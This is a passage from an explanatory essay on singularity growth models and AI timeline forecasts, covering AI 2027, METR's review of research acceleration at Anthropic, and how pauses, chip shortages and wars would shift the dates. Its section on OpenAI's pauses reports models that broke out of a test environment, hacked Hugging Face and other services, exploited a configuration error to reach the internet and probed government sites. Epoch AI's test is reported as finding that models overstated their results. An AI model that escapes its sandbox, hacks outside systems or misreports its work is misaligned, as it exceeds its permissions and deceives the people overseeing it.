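| AI-technology | many months to make enough new chips | about 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | years to build new factories | about 90% | 10²³-fold |

The chances are rough judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The last column gives estimates of how far effective compute (hardware combined with software efficiency) could rise before nearing physical limits. The full-stack figure assumes people use only energy captured on Earth.

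The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns seem to be higher. Historically, each doubling of spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower figure when only the thinking is automated, but probably still above 1. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so returns start at about 1 even if the design never improves. Any improvement in robot technology raises returns further, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

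The delays have a large effect on how fast output grows. Suppose one trip around a loop doubles its output. Output then grows 16-fold a year if a trip takes three months, doubles each year if it takes a year, and grows by only 26% a year if it takes three years.

Because training takes three months, Davidson and colleagues also think a takeoff lasting hours or days, such as Vinge's "hard takeoff", is very unlikely. They expect the delays to shorten as technology improves, and think effective compute might eventually double in about a day. They cite fruit flies as proof that matter can copy computing machinery that quickly, since a fruit fly population, and so its number of brains, can double in days. A day would still be a minimum doubling time, so by Ord's theorem even this growth would not become infinite at any finite date.

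The loops could also start at different times. In what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid explosion and then slows down. Years later, chip design and robot-run factories start a second acceleration. A failed software explosion would therefore not rule out a later singularity.

### A trigger followed by an asymptote, or by none

In these models, the automation of AI research is the trigger, and the returns and generation times determine what happens next. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes growth before and after that trigger. While people do the engineering, the growth rate of AI depends on human intelligence, which is constant, so AI improves exponentially. When AI matches its engineers, it replaces them, and growth becomes hyperbolic because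 its rate now depends on the AI's own intelligence.

Kendiukhov illustrated this with computer processors that double in performance every 18 months and start at a hundredth of human ability. They match people, which is the trigger, after about ten years, and the limit date follows 2.16 years later. If human ability were ten times higher, the trigger would come five years later but the gap would still be 2.16 years, so most of the uncertainty about the limit date comes from when the trigger happens.

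This short wait depends on the assumption that doubling AI's intelligence doubles the percentage rate at which it improves. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, the same trigger starts faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. Kendiukhov points out that the trend before the trigger can't distinguish these cases, because adjusting one constant makes either case fit that trend.

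A real changeover would probably be less sharp. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation wouldn't guarantee the explosion Good expected once machines could design better machines, because returns could diminish fast enough to prevent it. Full automation may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model people always keep some share of the tasks, and growth can still have a limit date if that share shrinks quickly enough.

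Kendiukhov notes that if AI sped up its own development before it matched human engineers, researchers could get some early evidence of how its growth rate depended on its ability, while people were still doing part of the work.

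## AI 2027 and how its date has moved

In 2026 researchers began to collect evidence of that kind. Among forecasters, the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relied on it most. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, fully automates its coding and then builds superintelligence, all in 2027. The group has since moved its own forecasts years later and then years earlier.

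When the scenario came out, the year in its title was already earlier than the authors' medians. (A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened.) Scott Alexander, who helped write it, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander and others had later medians, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

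The most likely year and the median can differ. If 2027 has a 20% chance and each year from 2028 to 2035 has 10%, then 2027 is the most likely year but the median is the end of 2030.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the team chose what seemed most likely for the scenario's large features, then added details it knew were individually unlikely. He thought the particular goals the scenario gives its AI systems had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. An error in such a detail is therefore weak evidence about whether the date is wrong.

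### From one threshold to the next

Kurzweil followed one curve to a level he had chosen. The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will reach each of several milestones, and how much each one speeds up progress to the next:

- Automated Coder (AC): the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI
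- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do all white-collar work
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks

The group's AI Futures Model runs many simulations of how AI might develop, each with different values for the unknown quantities. In every run, AI first takes over coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth doing. This speeds up research, which brings the later milestones closer together. Each author takes the median dates across the runs and adjusts them for whatever the model leaves out.

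The early part of the chain has the most data behind it. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it keeps doubling at a steady pace.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date moves when one of these estimates changes.

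| Estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed at the milestone | September 2028 |

Raising the final threshold from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months. Uncertainty about the starting point, which is how much AI already helps, can move the date by more than two and a half years. A good measurement of that help would therefore improve the forecast more than a better theory of what comes later.

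The model originally used METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. Its developers later saw "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether the time horizon is taking less time to double, and the answer changes the predicted date a great deal.

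The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the authors guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. All three methods gave similar dates in August.

The later milestones depend much more on judgement. Lifland lengthened his forecast because the model assumes that training data will keep pace with algorithms. Brendan Halstead, another author, set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his runs, in case the equations miss delays in real research. The August version also began to simulate the training runs that put software improvements into effect. This is a form of Ord's generation time, and it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

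### Later, then earlier

The group has changed which milestones it forecasts, so no single series of forecasts covers the whole period. The table lists the medians that can be dated and the main evidence behind each shift.

| Date | Forecaster and milestone | Median | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo, intelligence explosion | 2028 | had been 2027 when the project began |
| April 2025 | Lifland, TED-AI | 2031 | two models gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding, and he allowed for errors in them |
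| July 2025 | Lifland, TED-AI | 2033 | corrections to the models, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | Lifland, TED-AI | 2035 | early results from the AI Futures Model |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | late 2029 | the finished AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | mid-2028 | new evidence from early 2026 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, SAR | end of 2028 | similar dates from uplift, revenue and time horizons |
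| November 2026 | all the authors, SAR | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the April 2025 model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

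Newspapers covered the delay more than the reversal. In January 2026, one reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that such articles contained substantial errors. Some had mistaken the forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's view. The group admitted that it hadn't shown its old medians very prominently.

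Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with the scenario itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that the overall pace on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication, and dividing that time by the pace gives a revised date. At 75% of the pace, takeoff would begin after 28 months, in August 2027. At 60%, it would begin after 35 months, in March 2028.

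### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

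The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR said the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

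In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying pace. He thinks that interpretation no longer holds once internal models, which the public can't use, are included.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

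Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes the reasons for the 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Readers therefore have good reason to trust that METR believes its estimate, but they have much less evidence for judging whether it is right, since METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

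### The update of 10 November

Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, under a title that put the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's findings that AI now makes overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This fits METR's benchmark estimate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

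This result was very unlikely under their model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive any of the authors used, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The authors calculated that the real world was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. In February they had estimated AI's speed-up of research at 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date.

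All the authors now expect SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In January, Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035.

They used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
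| Growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The straight-line forecast for research taste assumes only that the recent pace continues, without further acceleration. The forecast from automated tasks also leaves out any speedup from automation. Davidson's model, by contrast, gives superintelligence in about a year only if software alone can sustain an explosion.

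The earliest date is the least convincing. To get it, the authors kept the old model and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's settings, the surviving runs come from the most extreme 4%. If the model gave 1.7 such a low chance because of an error, those runs contain the same error. The authors looked for one and could not reach strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implies slower growth in the speed-up than most of the surviving runs show. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

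The spread from February 2027 to mid-2028 also understates the uncertainty. Most of the methods depend on about a year of information from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, but the true acceleration is a factor of 1.4, the figure from all companies' models, then AI's speed-up is a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

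Doubling overall progress would require a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.

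Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is the square root of the product of labour and compute. Making discoveries two to three times as fast, with compute on its old trend, then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She stresses that this means every researcher working ten times faster, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

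Anthropic's staff reported a similar average speed-up, about 12, and Cotra found the match surprisingly good. But the reports came from informal polls that employees answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026), he calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computers for experiments, than give up its best AI. That already sounds close to SAR, and he doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with it.

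OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its people, to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this means researchers work only about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. This slightly understates AI's contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable model and the question leaves out whatever help it gave. Even so, 1.3 times and 12 times are very different figures for two leading companies in the same autumn.

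Tadepalli also suspects that much of the acceleration came from more compute for experiments. METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation but was less definite about compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. At 50%, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.45.

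His argument is plausible, but he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and does not have figures for it. Anthropic could settle the point by publishing the figures.

### Automated research at OpenAI and in Epoch AI's test

OpenAI's own figures show fast progress on small research tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

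OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target is several months later than most of the AI Futures Project's dates, and companies' targets tend to be optimistic.

A success rate that doubles in seven months is impressive, but it can't keep doubling for long because it can't exceed 100%. It is also hard to convert into a date for SAR. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably keep the ones they expect the agents to fail. Half a day's work is also a small part of a research project that takes months and requires somebody to decide what to try and notice when a result is wrong.

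Epoch AI tested that harder part in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models already knew about the method, so they were not inventing it, but they still did not fully solve the task.

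This is direct evidence about research taste, the second link in the AI Futures Project's chain, and it suggests that publicly available models were far from SAR. Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research, on tasks with checkable answers. AI may be much better at choosing among ideas than at coming up with them.

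The two sets of results are consistent if AI now saves researchers a lot of engineering time but contributes few of the important ideas. Research would then speed up until the supply of good ideas became the main limit. Anthropic's internal models may already be better than the ones Epoch AI tested, which also makes the evidence hard for outsiders to interpret.

Tadepalli also argues that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models would not have caught up so quickly if the companies with the best internal AI were pulling away from everyone else. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

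### Objections to the model, and the authors' replies

Critics have disputed the forecasts from the start, and in 2025 Lifland accepted some of the objections to the first timelines model and corrected it. The corrected versions had medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coding, but still gave it a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The team maintained that its forecast was the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one. That is a fair request, but the best available forecast can still be unreliable.

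Another objection was that the 65% grade came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's actual effect on research was far behind the scenario. The authors answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure. They attributed part of the gap to the scenario's starting level, which they now believe was too high because AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote *AI 2027*.

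In August, Kokotajlo became more confident because the forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons agreed, and he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied. But the same few people made all the guesses. They acknowledged they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, though they said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his estimates for it.

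The most important disagreement is about the last part of the chain, from SAR to TED-AI. The model treats this step as further AI research, which superhuman AI researchers would do quickly. Tadepalli replies that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually dispute this step. Some skills may need data from outside AI research that nobody can collect quickly. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds.

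Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously did, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A roughly twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of compute is evidence against the view of economists who thought the shortage would limit progress immediately. It doesn't rule out a shortage that limits progress later, which he had always considered more plausible.

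### Whether a moving date is a failed one

A forecast should change with new evidence, but the direction of the change should be hard to predict. Someone who knows they will choose a later date next year should choose it now. Forecasts that kept human-level AI 15 to 25 years away for decades failed this test. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later, which counts in its favour, although Lifland's median moved later twice in a row before moving earlier.

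Medians also exaggerate changes of opinion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of TED-AI before 2030 and 3% for each year from 2030 on, which puts the median in 2033. If new evidence raises the first figure to 50%, the median moves more than three years earlier, to the start of 2030.

The figure of less than 4% is harder to excuse because it was a forecast about the near future and, if METR is right, it failed within three months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this by asking why its model was wrong. But a very surprising measurement may itself be wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose model both Cotra and Tadepalli use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own range includes figures close to that. Treating 1.7 as settled therefore puts a great deal of weight on one partly hidden estimate.

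Mowshowitz thinks people should have moved their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration all along. Todd (2026) gives him some support in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and finds that almost all of them were too slow. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics did worst, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. By that standard, the AI Futures Project's mistake was moving its date towards the 2030s in 2025, not returning it to 2027.

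### What would count against 2027

If mid-2028 passes without SAR, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, every median date in the November table will have been too early. The forecasts could still have been reasonable, because a median leaves a large chance of a later date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

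Useful evidence should arrive sooner. The straight-line forecast requires Anthropic's recent pace to continue, so a return to the old rate on the capability index would undermine it within months. A finding that most of the acceleration came from extra compute for experiments would also undermine it. Epoch AI could also repeat its test with a new method that no model has seen. If mid-2027 models still achieved only a small part of the human gain in that test, SAR by the end of that year would look very unlikely.

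Intermediate predictions of this kind matter because the final milestones are hard to observe. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting when powerful AI will arrive, but calls for a more precise forecast with earlier steps to check. The AI Futures Project does better, since it publishes its model, its inputs and grades of its past predictions.

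Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so measurement may get worse just as it becomes most important. Written thresholds don't remove the problem. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold in July.

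SAR depends on a choice between all of a company's AI and all its human researchers, which no company is likely to face. OpenAI's survey comes closest to measuring SAR. If companies regularly asked their researchers what share of their colleagues they would give up to keep their AI, and published the answers, outsiders could see whether the figure was rising from 40% towards 100%.

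## What a pause, a war or a shortage would do to each model

The latest AI forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but OpenAI did so twice in 2026. Although the pauses lasted only weeks, they are a useful test because the same interruption affects a date, an asymptote and a trigger very differently.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it kept running

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release.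 That pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. But on 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as was a good deal of work on Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August the company had judged that Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

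The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the most advanced models also stopped, and restarted along with training. During the pause the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

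OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how long the delays were. The two pauses add up to about 25 days. That may overstate the delay, since other research continued, or understate it, since the largest run was on hold for longer.

The new safeguards could eventually delay research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that applied to all of the company's research, and progress were proportional to the square root of the remaining computing power, a year's research would take about 13 months. This overestimates the delay because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything so closely, but a small permanent slowdown can soon add up to a longer delay than a short pause.

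### Losing half of what exists

A disaster could do more than stop growth. It could destroy half of whatever a model measures, such as people, output or computing power.

An exponential needs one doubling time to recover from a halving, whenever it happens. On the hyperbola x = C/(T − t), the time left before the limit date T is C/x, so halving x doubles the time left. If the limit was 20 years away, it is now 40 years away, and if it was two years away, it is now four. The same proportional loss therefore delays the limit date by fewer years the later it comes.

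Roodman's curve for world output falls between these cases. If we ignore steady losses and later shocks, the time left is proportional to 1/Y^0.55, where Y is output. Halving output multiplies the time left by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The 28 years from 2019 to his median date of 2047 would become about 41, moving the date to 2060. Doubling output would shorten the wait to about 19 years, so a loss delays the date by more than a proportionally equal gain brings it forward. A 3% loss, roughly the fall in world output in the pandemic year of 2020, would add about six months.

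Roodman names climate change, nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic among the most likely causes of a very large loss. In his equation, even halving the world economy would delay the singularity by only 13 years. But the equation assumes that the survivors would keep investing and inventing as an economy of that size always had, which seems optimistic after a nuclear war.

The table compares such a loss with a one-year stop, after which growth continues from where it left off.

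| Model | Years left | After losing half | After a one-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 18 months, approaching a chosen threshold | 20 | 21.5 | 21 |
| Hyperbola, far from its limit | 20 | 40 | 21 |
| Hyperbola, close to its limit | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Roodman's curve, from 2019 | 28 | 41 | 29 |
| Trigger with a 10% chance each year | 10 on average | no level to halve | 11 on average |

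Kurzweil's formula for computing includes the calendar year, so growth depends on the date and not on how much computing exists. If computing per dollar fell to half the formula's value and remained at half, his threshold would come only about eight months late. His view that wars barely affect the trend is therefore partly built into the equation.

A shock can lengthen one of the intervals in a milestone list, which also has no level to halve. In the series of 90, 30, 10 years and so on, the limit comes after 135 years. If a war stretches the second interval to 40 years and each later interval is still a third of the one before, the limit comes after 150 years, so a ten-year delay in one interval postpones the limit by 15 years. If the later intervals keep their original lengths, the limit is postponed by only ten years.

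If the singularity depends on an unpredictable trigger, a shock changes the expected wait by changing the chance that the trigger happens in a given year. With a 10% chance each year, the expected wait is ten years. If a lasting shock halves the chance to 5%, the expected wait doubles to 20 years. If the chance instead returns to 10% after five years, the shock adds a little more than two years. Ten years without the trigger would be unsurprising with or without the shock, so nobody would see either delay in the data.

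### Why a full stop may cost less than its own length

A process is self-contained if its growth depends only on its present level. If such a process stops for a year, its level stays the same, so it then continues along the same curve one year late. This is true of exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and everything in between. A one-year pause therefore lengthens the wait by a twentieth if the limit is 20 years away, and by half if it is two years away.

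AI research isn't self-contained, because chip factories can keep working while a company's training runs are paused. In the economists' equation for AI software, reaching a given level of efficiency takes a fixed total amount of research input, and more chips supply that input faster. Suppose the input grows with the square root of the number of chips, and the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. Research then gets through 58% more each year than the year before. After a one-year pause, researchers make up the lost work with a larger stock of chips:

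- a result that was three years away comes less than four months late
- a result that was one year away comes about eight months late

A pause can also delay a company for longer than the pause itself lasts. If customers leave, investors withdraw or a research team breaks up, the company restarts from a weaker position. OpenAI avoided most of this by continuing to serve its customers, whose payments help to buy chips.

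### Taiwan, export controls and the supply of chips

Growth in chip supply has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A tenfold increase now takes about 30 months, up from about 15 at the earlier pace.

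METR nevertheless estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up over the past year, so slower growth in chip sales doesn't necessarily slow AI progress immediately. This doesn't show that chips are unimportant, since sales were still growing very fast.

Losing Taiwan's factories would be far more serious, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade or war would cut the supply of new chips but leave existing data centres elsewhere running. If world production fell by nine-tenths and then grew 2.5-fold a year again, it would take two and a half years to regain its old level and would remain that far behind its old path. The real delay could be much longer, because chip factories take years to build and depend on equipment from only a few suppliers.

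How much this would delay a singularity depends on whether AI has already taken over AI research. Before then, researchers need new chips to train and test larger models, so the shortage would probably delay the trigger. Afterwards, AI could keep improving its software on existing chips. Destroying half of those chips would multiply the time left by only about 1.4 if, as before, research input grows with the square root of the number of chips. A limit ten years away would then be 14 years away, and a limit one year away would be 17 months away. An explosion that also needed new chip designs and factories would be delayed until production recovered.

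A war could also speed up some AI work, as the Second World War sped up the development of computers. Governments might take over the remaining chips and spend heavily on military systems, though that wouldn't necessarily help research into better AI.

Export controls mostly change who gets the chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. If American companies buy the chips that Chinese companies can't, the controls delay China and could slightly speed up the leading American labs. The controls might therefore barely change a forecast of when the first company will automate its research, but they could change a forecast for China a lot.

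### The fall in AI shares

In December 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported that a leading index of chip makers' shares had lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. Such a fall makes new data centres harder to finance but leaves existing computers running, so its main effect on AI would come a year or more later.

If chip supply grew 1.5-fold instead of 2.5-fold for one year and then returned to its old pace, it would stay only about seven months behind its earlier trend. A permanent slowdown to 1.5-fold a year would matter much more, because a tenfold increase would then take more than five and a half years instead of two and a half.

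The crash is a weak reason to doubt forecasts for 2027, because companies have already installed or ordered many of the chips they will use that year. It is a better reason to doubt forecasts for the 2030s that depend on spending growing at the recent pace. Investors could be wrong, and prices could recover before companies cancel anything.

### A slowdown that everyone agrees to

OpenAI's pauses also show how little one company can slow AI progress by itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. If the leading company pauses for six months and a rival is three months behind, the best AI will arrive at most three months late. If the company that pauses is not in the lead, there may be no delay.

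An international agreement could remove that problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump also said that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

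The length of the delay would depend on what the agreement covered. A one-year halt to training might delay a result by four to eight months if chip production continued, as in the earlier example. If the agreement also froze the supply of chips and stopped all research, the delay would be close to a full year.

A pause would be least reliable if the trigger is an unexpected idea. Inspectors can find a huge data centre much more easily than a few researchers with a new algorithm. An agreement that limits only large training runs might therefore leave much of the yearly chance of a discovery in place. The researchers would probably still need a large data centre to make full use of their discovery, though.

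### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Population decline would act much more slowly. The economist Charles Jones (2022) studied what happens when the population producing ideas keeps shrinking in *The End of Economic Growth?*. In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers. Suppose knowledge grows by 2% a year now and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. The growth rate then also shrinks by 1% a year, to 1.98% after one year, and knowledge levels off at about seven times its current level. There is neither a limit date nor steady exponential growth.

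Population growth and income growth can be only loosely linked for a long time. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Income per person grew at a fairly steady rate over the same period, averaging about 1.7% a year. Rising education and a growing share of people working in research can make up for slower population growth, but not forever.

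A population decline would not affect forecasts for 2027 or 2029, since world population is still growing. It matters if the trigger needs another century of human research. Jones allowed that AI might produce enough ideas to sustain growth with fewer people, in which case the decline would matter only if it began well before AI could do so.

### Whether a pause caused by AI comes from outside

An earthquake that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would clearly be an exogenous shock, because AI progress does not cause earthquakes. OpenAI's pauses are harder to classify. Models that could not hack would not have broken into Hugging Face, so the progress that the forecasts describe helped to cause the pauses.

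The August measures were also partly planned. Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI told Axios that the new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. A forecaster who had read the policy could have predicted that sufficiently capable models would lead to a pause, but not the month it would happen.

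The September pause looks more like an accident, since it began with a configuration error. But a weaker model might not have found the error or known how to use it. The timing of such incidents may be random even as their average number rises with capability. A forecast that treats each one as unrelated bad luck would then underestimate future delays. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

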